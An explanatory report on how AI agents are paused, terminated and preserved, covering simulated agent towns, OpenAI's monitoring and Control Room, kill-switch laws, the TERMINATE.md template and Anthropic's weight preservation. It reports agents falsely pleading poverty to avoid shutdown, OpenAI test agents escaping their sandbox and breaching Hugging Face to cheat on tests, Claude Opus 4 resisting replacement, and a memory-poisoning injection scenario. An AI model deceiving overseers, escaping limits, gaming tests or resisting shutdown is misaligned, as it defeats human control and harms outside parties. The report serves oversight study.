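An agent that is short of credits can ask others for help, and some agents did so dishonestly. In a typical message, the agent claimed to have no credits, warned that it would shut down and asked for one credit, although the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such cases in the Claude world, 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world.

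The Claude world had no crimes, so a safety test that counted only crimes would have given it a perfect score. Its first suspicious messages date from 7 April, more than a week into the run, so a one-week test would have missed them. Of the 29 messages flagged in the Claude world, Akkil and colleagues excluded 11 that belonged to declared experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would respond. That left 18 cases, but if an agent sent the same plea to five others, it was counted five times. The researchers estimate that all 29 messages came from about six episodes.

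The paper does not report how many pleas were honest, so the share that were false is unknown. It also does not report how often the lies worked. The prompt showed every agent a rough range for each resident's balance, which gave recipients some way to check a plea. Showing the exact balance would have been an easy improvement.

A plea can also be partly true. The Mira in the Grok world, a different agent from the one that voted for its own removal, announced that its energy was at 0% and that it was dying. The ledger shows that it had about 15 credits at the time, so it was not poor. But it was still in danger, because it never recharged and unspent credits do not keep an agent alive.

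These lies could not change the trigger, because the software calculates energy and credits and an agent at zero dies whatever it claims. They could only persuade others to delay a death, possibly harming an agent that really had nothing. A rule that granted extra time to any agent reporting an emergency would be easier to exploit, and so would the "I am healthy" signal in Sterritt and Hinchey's work if a manager accepted it without checking.

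Reports about other agents are no safer as a trigger. One agent in the Gemini world filed a complaint in which it denied that an agent called Spark had stolen anything, although the logs recorded a theft by Spark. Another correctly accused a neighbour of theft and arson.

Automatic lie detection made its own mistakes, including over that true accusation. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash screen 70,489 actions and then checked its 81 deception flags against the ledger and other records:

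| Result of the check | Flags |
| --- | --- |
| Verified deception, including false pleas | 39 |
| Declared experiment | 11 |
| Not deception | 14 |
| Impossible to verify | 17 |

Several of the 14 mistaken flags concerned agents that had truthfully reported a crime. If a flag had been enough to terminate an agent, these witnesses would have been terminated. A termination rule is much safer when it is based on records that the agents cannot write, such as the ledger, and when pleas and accusations are treated as reasons to check those records.

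### Voting as a trigger

Agents voting on a removal can consider facts that no single number captures, such as provocation or a sincere attempt to make amends. But this requires agents to take part and judge for themselves, and the worlds differed greatly in how much their agents did each.

In the Claude world, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this rubber-stamping. On the first day the agents approved a dozen measures, including a tax on inactive agents. If they had approved removal proposals as readily, whoever wrote those proposals would have largely decided who stayed. No agent was removed, so the run does not test this.

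However, the 98% figure probably overstates their agreement. A proposal passed as soon as six agents had joined the proposer, and the average number of votes per proposal was 5.7, so up to three agents may have had no chance to vote against a measure before it passed. Keeping removal votes open for a fixed time would be fairer, because the target and any late objectors could respond.

Agents in the mixed world voted more than those in any other, but their approval rate was close to 55%, and Akkil and colleagues describe anything below that level as gridlock. In its post, Emergence AI instead treats the disagreement as a sign of real debate. Both readings are possible. A high threshold protects agents from a narrow majority, but it also protects harmful agents when the others cannot agree. The GPT-5-mini agents submitted proposals but never voted on them, so no agent in their world was removed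 by vote, although the rules allowed it.

The Gemini world may be the clearest warning about relying on votes to stop misconduct. Its approval rate was in the range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy, and its agents had 15 days to remove the worst offenders, but they removed nobody, and crimes were still rising when the run ended.

Agents can also bargain over votes. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes in four days. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could verify only two completed deals. In one, agents swapped votes without payment, and in the other, the recipient returned the credits. The small number of completed deals is reassuring, but under a 70% rule a single traded vote can decide whether an agent continues to exist.

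## OpenAI's automatic pause and the laws on stopping AI systems

In Emergence World, the agents vote on whether to remove a member of their group. OpenAI splits the decision to pause its research agents between software and people. A monitoring model raises an alarm, and staff have half an hour to show that the alarm is false.

OpenAI adopted this procedure after an attack in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI agents that should have had no internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the tests by finding the answers. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

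### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the procedure works:

1. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools for signs such as unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
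3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for issuing the alert, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. The monitoring covers tool use during reinforcement learning and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it covers all tool use. The monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

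In this version, only the default is automatic, and a person still has to carry out the pause. OpenAI does not explain what happens if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building them.

The rule needs an alarm to trigger it, so it would not have helped in July, when OpenAI was not running these monitors on the tests in question. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant.

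OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alarm went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so even a full half-hour of review would have ended long before the breach. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new attack would be.

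An incident in September is better evidence because the monitor was running live. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

A stopping rule cannot act on an attack that its monitor misses, and one success does not show how often that happens. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. These figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, so they may not apply to current monitoring.

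### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that lets a monitor stop a research job directly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job receives an ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that ID still has permission. If a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission, and the model produces nothing more for that job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to reduce the number of checks.

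If Control Room fails, every job loses permission until the service works again. This closely resembles the stay-alive signal that Sterritt and Hinchey proposed for spacecraft, but here losing the signal interrupts the work instead of destroying anything. An outage could halt all the affected research at once, but OpenAI could resume it afterwards. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this protection already applied to research on the most advanced models and would cover the rest within days.

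The automatic pause ends the job's access to model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program itself may continue to run, so commands the model has already issued could still take effect. Control Room marks the job as terminated, but the pause is closer to a suspension, because the model's weights are unaffected and a researcher could presumably start the same work again under a new ID.

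It is unclear how often the monitor acts without a person. Neither Raj nor CIOL reports whether the 30-minute review still applies, and OpenAI has published no figures on stops or false alarms.

A similar check could be built into hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with a valid authorization. An agent could not get around the check by changing its own software, but the think tank says such chips would need better protection against sophisticated attacks.

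### What a default to stop changes

With an ordinary stop button, an agent continues until a person stops it. With a default to stop, the agent continues only if a person decides in time that the alarm was false. Under a final termination rule, a person cannot decide to let the agent continue.

| Situation | Stop button | Default to stop | Final termination rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reaches a decision | The agent continues | The agent pauses | The agent ends |
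| A reviewer finds that the alarm was false | The agent continues | The agent continues or resumes | The agent has already ended |
| Too many alarms arrive at once | Harmful agents continue | Sound agents pause along with harmful ones | Sound agents end along with harmful ones |

OpenAI's August procedure belongs in the middle column only if its staff follow it. Control Room can enforce the default without them.

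Whether the default makes sense depends on the cost of a false alarm. If q is the share of alarms that are real, D the damage that a stop prevents when the alarm is real, and C the cost of stopping a sound agent, stopping is worthwhile on average when

qD > (1 − q)C.

Suppose that one alarm in 20 is real and each interruption costs $500. A pause is then worthwhile if it prevents more than $9,500 of damage per real alarm. If termination also destroyed memory worth $20,000, it would have to prevent a further $380,000 of damage per real alarm to be worthwhile. A paused agent can do no more damage, so termination would prevent more than a pause only when reviewers would otherwise release a harmful agent by mistake. For most agents, preventing those mistakes is unlikely to save $380,000 per real alarm.

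### Software or a person

The July attack shows why speed matters and why a 30-minute review is slow. One agent hesitated because it recognized that its next step was unauthorized, but it continued after another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

The number of agents is a separate problem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Stopping by default pauses any agents that nobody has had time to review. However, a hostile agent could exploit this by causing false alarms about its rivals, much as faulty agents could send false death messages to their neighbours in Olsen and Siegelmann's system.

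A person can consider things that an alarm does not. Some agents in the July attack refused to take part, and a few acted destructively to stop others from transferring private data. A rule that terminated every agent behaving destructively would have terminated those few as well. But human judgement was no guarantee, since people at OpenAI had seen the early signs and the tests still went ahead.

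People also want someone to be accountable for the decision. An automatic stop shifts responsibility to whoever chose the metric and the threshold. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so that people can at least tell whom to ask.

Stopping an agent can leave work half-finished, as Check Point warned. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether the money has gone and correct any customer records the agent changed. An immediate stop still helps because it prevents further payments.

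The strongest argument for having a human decide whether to stop an agent is that stopping it could harm the people and systems that depend on it. If an agent controls part of a power network, pausing it for half an hour might do more harm than letting it finish. The owner can reduce this risk by preparing a backup, but someone who knows the network would need to decide in advance when the software may switch to it.

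Most of the other arguments for a human decision concern what happens after the stop, so they are compatible with an automatic pause, but they suggest that a person should approve the restart. In early July, OpenAI repaired the system its agents had misused and resumed the tests without understanding how the agents had been communicating. The agents were online again by 8 July.

OpenAI has since been more cautious. After the attack, it examined each paused workload separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also says it paused access to a long-running model that had behaved badly in internal use, then created new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. After the September incident, the company paused training of its most capable models. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

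Commercial products also differ in who decides. Trust3 AI's product can act on a score alone, while CrowdStrike's waits for an administrator. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream advertises its stops as reversible because they revoke one agent's access.

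### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law yet requires AI companies to be able to stop their systems. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require this. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, within days of when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November and that Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress.

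The bill covers a system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, is offered to outside users, and earned its company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model's output, cut off users and shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only slow a system down or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

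The measures do not include deletion, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

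These are ways to contest an order. The bill has no separate procedure for restarting a system, and it does not specify what a company must repair or prove, or who must approve the restart. This is a serious omission, given how OpenAI's restart in early July turned out.

The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The red-teaming exclusion might not cover the attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the attack might still fall under the wider phrase "other structured testing". Congress could resolve this by making the bill cover any test that affects outsiders.

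### Other laws and official guidance

IT Brew mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, but gives no further details. It may or may not be connected with the bill on catastrophic risks that, according to Semafor, senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were drafting that month.

California has not imposed a stop either. Gulf News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom, in an executive order, asked experts for recommendations, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks of whether the shutoffs work.

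The European Union has gone further, though the relevant rules do not apply yet. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, which may require more than cutting the power. JetStream's announcement prematurely claims that the Act "now requires" this. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

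The Next Web reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. A company could comply and still keep the weights or offer the model outside the EU.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance in August. According to Gulf News, the guidance advises that emergency controls may have to restrict an agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure running its model, because stopping the agent's process may not be enough. Control Room cuts the agent's connection to that infrastructure.

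Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, wrote their report for the Australian government, which published it under the name of its AI Safety Institute. The report makes no policy recommendations. It contributes to the question of stopping agents mainly by distinguishing systems according to who governs the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can act on all of them. If several organizations share a system, each can act only on its own agents and needs common rules for the rest. The open internet has no central authority. Homeland Security could order OpenAI to stop its own service, but that order would not stop a copy of an openly available model on someone else's computer.

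| Measure | Halt or deletion | Who triggers it | Restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Halt or a milder limit, with weights preserved | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Appeals, but no restart procedure |
| Senate bill | Shutdown | Not reported | Not reported |
| California's executive order | Neither yet | Left to later recommendations | Left to later recommendations |
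| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to halt safely | A human overseer | No procedure |
| NCSC guidance | Advice on halting | Not reported | Not reported |
| Australian report | Requires neither | Depends on who governs the agents | Sets no rule |

None of these measures is known to require deletion, and none requires terminating an agent based on a number alone.

### A worker's account

European law is much stricter about software that makes decisions about people. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people such as couriers and drivers who find work through digital platforms. Software may monitor them, but a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. If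 the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

Several reasons for these rules also apply to software agents. An agent's score may fall because its model provider had an outage, just as a courier's rating may fall because a road was closed. In both cases, a person who checks why the number fell can prevent a mistake. Written reasons would also help an agent's owner choose whether to repair the agent, replace it or dispute the decision.

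The directive also protects the staff who review decisions from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the software. This protection would be worth copying, because an OpenAI employee who pauses a large training run may cost the company a lot of money, and the 30-minute rule is of little use if employees are afraid to follow it.

The imbalance of power between a platform and a worker applies only partly to the operators of agents. A large company can easily absorb the loss of one agent, but a person whose business depends on a single agent may be almost as vulnerable as a driver who works through a platform. On Bittensor, the operator of a removed miner has no formal appeal. It would make sense to give the operator a right to reasons and a review there too.

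Other reasons depend on the worker being a person. A courier who loses an account can lose the income that pays the rent, and the directive's protections for health and personal data have no obvious equivalent for a program. Compensation would have to go to the agent's owner.

This difference matters most for suspension. The directive requires a human decision even for a temporary suspension, because a courier suspended by mistake loses wages every day. The same requirement for software agents would prohibit Control Room from pausing a job until a person agreed. A paused agent loses no wages, although its owner or customers may lose money, and an agent left running for an hour could do far more damage than a courier could.

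## TERMINATE.md: what is kept and what is destroyed after termination

The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve the data of a system it has stopped, but the bill has no procedure for restarting the system. TERMINATE.md (2026), a template for a plain-text file that developers add to an agent's project folder, includes one. The file sets out when the agent must shut down permanently, which records to keep, and what a person must do before a restart.

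The project Agentik.md wrote the template and published it under a free licence in March 2026, as one of twelve templates. Agentik.md's *The AI Agent Safety Standard* presents the twelve as a standard but doesn't yet name a founder, and the web address terminate.md is for sale. Agentik.md's *The AI Agent Safety Stack* claims that most agent frameworks have built-in support for the files but gives no evidence, and there is no public sign that any company uses TERMINATE.md. More than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a file of general instructions for coding agents, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). The template is still worth examining because it has explicit rules for evidence and restarts, which most termination rules don't specify.

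### What triggers the shutdown

By default, any of seven events ends the agent, and each project can change the list:

- a confirmed security breach
- an attempt to send data out without authorization
- a severe policy violation
- a legal hold, which is an order to preserve material for a court case or investigation
- three emergency stops within 24 hours
- a cost of more than $1,000 in a single session
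- an instruction from an authorized person

Only the cost and the number of stops are simple trigger metrics. A person or another program has to determine whether a breach is real or a violation is severe, and the template does not explain how.

The emergency stops come from a companion template, KILLSWITCH.md (2026), whose default limits include $50 of spending and five failures in a row. These defaults work poorly together. If staff restart an agent with a fresh $50 limit after each stop, it is terminated at its third stop, after spending $150, long before it could spend $1,000. An outage at the model provider could also lead to termination. Five failed calls in a row cause a stop, so if staff restart an agent twice during the outage, it is terminated after fifteen failed calls, although nothing is wrong with it.

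Agentik.md counts stops in order to break the cycle of restarts and make somebody investigate. That is sensible, but a suspension would achieve both too.

### The shutdown sequence

Once a trigger fires, the agent is supposed to carry out five steps:

1. It stops at once and abandons unfinished tasks.
2. It revokes its keys, tokens and other access.
3. It saves its session log, actions, calls to outside services and memory, and computes a checksum.
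4. It alerts staff through channels such as email and Slack.
5. It writes a lock file that records the time, the trigger and the location of the evidence. The agent looks for this file whenever it starts and refuses to run if it finds one.

TERMINATE.md calls the result "irreversible without human intervention", which is a much weaker claim than "irreversible". The agent can't restart automatically, but people can restart it after they document the cause, fix it, test the fix and then delete the lock file. Because the rules define this procedure, the stop is a suspension with strict conditions.

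The order of the steps causes problems. An agent that has revoked all its access in step 2 may be unable to send an email in step 4. If it crashes while saving evidence, before it has written the lock, many servers would restart it automatically. It would be safer to write the lock first and have a separate program with its own credentials run the whole sequence. A separate program would also help if an attacker controls the agent, since the agent then can't be trusted to shut itself down.

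The lock is also easy to get around. It protects only one folder, so a copy of the project on another machine will start normally unless the lock file was copied too. TERMINATE.md says that no automation can bypass the restart checklist, but its sample code checks only whether the lock exists, and anyone with access to the folder could delete the lock without investigating anything. The sample code also can't run as printed, because it calls six functions it never defines. TERMINATE.md's *Knowledge Centre* acknowledges that enforcement depends on whoever builds the agent.

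### What to copy

An archive can serve as evidence or as a means of restarting the agent, and the two uses call for different contents.

| Part of the agent | Use as evidence | Use in a restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and instructions | Show what the agent had stored and been told | The agent needs them to continue with its history |
| Tool settings and code | Show what the agent was able to do | The agent needs them to reach its tools |
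| Model version | Helps to explain the agent's behaviour | The provider must still offer it |
| Logs, including blocked actions | Show what happened and in what order | The agent can run without them |
| Credentials | A list with the time of each revocation is enough | The agent needs new ones |

By default, TERMINATE.md's archive contains the log, actions, calls and memory, but not the model version or tool settings. Investigators could learn a lot from the archive, but anyone rebuilding the agent on a new machine would have to find the missing details elsewhere, and the provider might have retired the model.

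A copy made for restarting an agent can also be inadequate as evidence, because it shows the agent's final memory but not necessarily which message put a particular note there. Rerunning the agent may not identify the message either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

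US government guidance recommends keeping more than the template does. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it advises them to preserve model weights, intermediate versions from training, the agent's environment, network logs and rejected actions, to the extent necessary for an investigation. An operator that rents its model can't copy the weights and can only record which version it used.

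Companies that retire agents for ordinary reasons care more about being able to restart them. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends deactivating an agent without fully removing it. He would first review its last 60 days of activity to find out who relies on it, then archive its prompts, knowledge base, context and guardrails, and be ready to bring it back quickly. This is good advice when the replacement may disappoint, because the company can return to the old agent while it fixes the new one.

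In the same article, Will Pocknell of Insight, another technology company, describes a much more thorough cleanup, "almost as if the agent never existed". The two approaches are compatible if a company removes the agent's access everywhere and keeps its records in one protected place.

### Protecting the copy

A checksum is a short number computed from a file. TERMINATE.md uses SHA-256, a method in which changing a single character of the archive almost certainly produces a different checksum. If a checksum computed a year later matches the first, the archive has not changed in between. The match does not show that the log was complete or true to begin with.

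The checksum is also weak evidence that the archive is unaltered if the same person can change both. TERMINATE.md stores them in the same project folder, and its alert to staff includes the location of the evidence but not the checksum. Adding the checksum to that alert would take almost no work and would give staff a second copy that the agent can't change.

Records that the agent never controlled are better still. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on the logs of the systems it acted on. Emergence AI checked its simulated agents' claims of poverty against the town's ledger for the same reason.

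Access controls determine who can read, change or run the copy. In a sealed archive, the operator encrypts the agent's state, gives the key to people who don't run the agent, and allows them to open the archive only for stated purposes. Splitting the key protects against both loss and theft. Suppose that any two of three people can open the archive, and that each has a 5% chance of losing their part, independently of the others. The chance that at least two lose it is

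3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 5% if one person holds the whole key. The same calculation applies to theft, since a thief would need two parts. Three people in one office, with their parts on the same server, would lose most of this protection.

### Revocation and temporary holds

An agent may prove its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to it. The internet standard for certificates, RFC 5280, lets the issuer suspend a certificate by putting it on hold, then either lift the hold or revoke the certificate permanently. Revocation for any reason other than a hold is final for that certificate, but it doesn't necessarily terminate the agent, because the issuer can still give the agent a new one. Industry rules forbid holds for public website certificates, so the option is mainly for companies that issue certificates to their own agents.

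A hold is appropriate when an alarm may be false, because the agent can resume with the same certificate. It is the wrong choice if somebody may have copied the agent's secret key, because lifting the hold would also restore any thief's access.

Revoking all of an agent's access is hard because agents collect many kinds of it. Saul (2026), who leads AWS's team for customer security incidents, advises listing an agent's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. Pocknell points out that an agent with a Microsoft Entra identity may be able to use Google Cloud because of a setting on Google's side, which is easy to miss and can remain after the agent has gone. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends a separate key for each agent, so that the owner knows which agent is responsible if a key keeps running up charges in a loop. He has also used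 a broker that obtains access on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds a key that it could leak or leave in its archive.

### Destroying the encryption key

Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. The operator encrypts the agent's state from the start and later destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on hard-to-reach backup tapes.

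Suppose an agent's state is stored in 20 places, and staff have an independent 99% chance of deleting each copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all 20 are encrypted with one key, and only two copies of that key exist, the chance that a copy of the key survives is about 2%.

The calculation assumes that nobody has an unencrypted copy. In its guidelines on erasing storage media, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns against relying on key destruction if a device held sensitive data before encryption began. A developer may also have exported the memory to a laptop, or the agent may have sent parts of it to other agents. If several agents share a key, destroying it erases all of their memories.

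Even deleting a key can be reversible for a while. Amazon's key-management service waits seven to thirty days before it deletes a key, and customers can cancel during that time. The wait protects against mistakes, but until it ends, the agent is only suspended, and an operator should not describe its data as destroyed.

An operator can't prove that an agent is unrecoverable, because a search for copies may have missed one. Outsiders should therefore treat a claim of permanent destruction as covering only the copies the operator knows of. On Ethereum, by contrast, anyone can verify that a key is permanently retired, because the rule is public and doesn't depend on deleting anything.

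### Why an operator might never restore an agent

The safety argument against restoring a terminated agent is that its saved state may contain whatever went wrong. Its memory may contain false facts or instructions that an attacker planted, and its settings may contain a backdoor. If the archive includes working credentials, a thief who copied them can use them again. Restoring the agent would bring these problems back, perhaps after the people who understood the incident have left.

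A terminated agent can also remain dangerous even if it is never restored. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings may affect other agents after the original run has ended. It recommends disabling anything that could restart the work and stopping any work that other agents have already begun based on that information.

The argument is strong because inspection is unreliable. A planted instruction can look like an ordinary note and take effect only when a certain customer writes or a certain date arrives. A person who can read 50 notes carefully probably can't do the same for 50,000.

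However, this is an argument against running the compromised state, and an operator could avoid that without destroying it by restoring the agent in isolation, restoring an earlier state, or keeping the archive sealed. US guidance also allows restarts. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend rebuilding from verified copies of the weights, code and settings, testing the safeguards before the restart, and replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. *Safe AI Evaluation* similarly requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the operator reuses.

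Destruction still makes sense for items that are dangerous in themselves, such as stolen passwords or instructions for a weapon.

### An agent with poisoned memory

Suppose a purchasing agent works for a manufacturer with 50 suppliers and saves five notes a day. On day 200, the agent receives an email that appears to come from one supplier. The email contains a hidden instruction to pay that supplier's invoices into a new account, and the agent saves the instruction as a note. On day 230, an accountant notices the false payments and the company terminates the agent. The agent has 1,150 notes by then, and the company keeps each nightly backup for 35 days.

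**Restoring in isolation.** Staff start a copy of the agent on a machine with a dummy payment system, no network connection and no real credentials. If they replay the supplier's latest invoice, the agent tries to pay the wrong account, and they can trace the note. Without that clue, they might test invoices at random. If one invoice in 50 comes from this supplier, 100 random tests have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing the problem, and reducing that to below 1% takes about 230 tests. A second planted note that takes effect only in December could pass every test. A capable agent might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a risk that *Safe AI Evaluation* raises for tests in general. Isolation is therefore useful for studying the agent, but passing these tests is weak evidence that it is safe.

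**Restoring an earlier state.** The company restores the backup from the night before day 200. It loses about 150 notes, nearly all of them sound, including any about promises the agent made to suppliers in the last month. Staff can check the important ones and enter them again. This works only because the accountant noticed the problem before day 240, by which time the company would have deleted its last clean backup. The email may still be in the inbox, so the company has to remove it and stop the agent from treating text in emails as instructions, or the restored agent could save the same note again. If the original agent is still running somewhere, the company has to stop it first, since two copies could pay the same invoice twice, much as two copies of an Ethereum validator can sign conflicting messages.

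**Keeping the archive sealed.** Nobody runs the old agent. The company starts a new one from its standard template, and investigators read the archive. The planted note can't trigger payments, but the new agent has no information about the suppliers until staff copy it over. If the investigators use a language model to read the 1,150 notes, the model could follow the planted instruction, so it should have no access to payments.

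This company's best course is probably to restore the earlier state and keep the later one sealed as evidence. If nobody could tell when the poisoning happened, a new agent would be safer. Destroying everything would prevent the old agent from making another false payment, but it would also destroy the record of which email caused the problem and which other agents received the false account number. Those agents might then keep paying the thief.

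### Keeping records and deleting personal data

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, and the organizations that use them, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027 or later. TERMINATE.md keeps logs for 90 days by default, about half the Act's minimum, although the project advertises the template as a way to comply with the Act.

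Its legal references contain other errors. It cites Article 5 of the Act for procedures to withdraw a system, but that article lists prohibited uses of AI. It also links the 90 days to Article 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but that article covers telling people that a breach has exposed their data and sets no retention period. Ninety days may also be too short for a legal hold, which is one of the template's own triggers and normally lasts until the case is over, sometimes years later.

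Recent incidents also suggest that 90 days is too short. In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga executive lists three slow responses from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that involved Gemini. If each company had retired its agent on the day of the incident and kept the archive for 90 days, OpenAI's archive would have expired only six days after it notified Australia, and Google's would have expired before it confirmed the breach.

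A company also can't lawfully keep everything forever, because an agent's memory and logs may contain personal data such as names, addresses and complaints. The GDPR lets an organization keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and people can ask it to erase data about them. The regulation makes exceptions for data that the organization must keep by law or needs for legal claims. These exceptions reduce the conflict with the AI Act, because a customer generally can't force a company to erase a log that the law requires it to keep. But they don't cover a complete copy of the agent's memory kept in case the company wants the agent back.

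National Law Review recommends reconciling the duties before an incident. A company could set separate retention periods, for example six months or more for required logs and 30 days for a copy kept only for rollback. It would pause deletion of anything under a legal hold.

Erasing one person's data from an archive invalidates the archive's checksum. The company can avoid this by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key before it builds the archive, and computing the checksum from the encrypted version. When a customer has a right to erasure, the company destroys that customer's key. This makes the data unreadable without changing the archive, so the checksum still matches. Whether this counts as erasure in law may depend on how certain it is that no copy of the key survives. The company has to plan for this in advance, because adding separate keys later would change the archive.

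## Anthropic's promise to keep model weights

TERMINATE.md is meant for agents that have gone wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, retires even models that work well, because it needs the computing capacity for newer ones. People choose which model to retire and when. Anthropic keeps the weights so that it can run the model again, but it has no set procedure for doing so, so retirement falls somewhere between suspension and termination.

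### What Anthropic promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

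Anthropic gives four reasons for the promise. The first is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no ethical option. The second reason is that some users value a particular model, and the third is that researchers want to study old ones. The last, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

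Storing a model is much cheaper than offering it to the public, since the cost of public access grows roughly in line with the number of models. Storing the weights still makes a retirement reversible. The mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and quickly brought it back after users protested.

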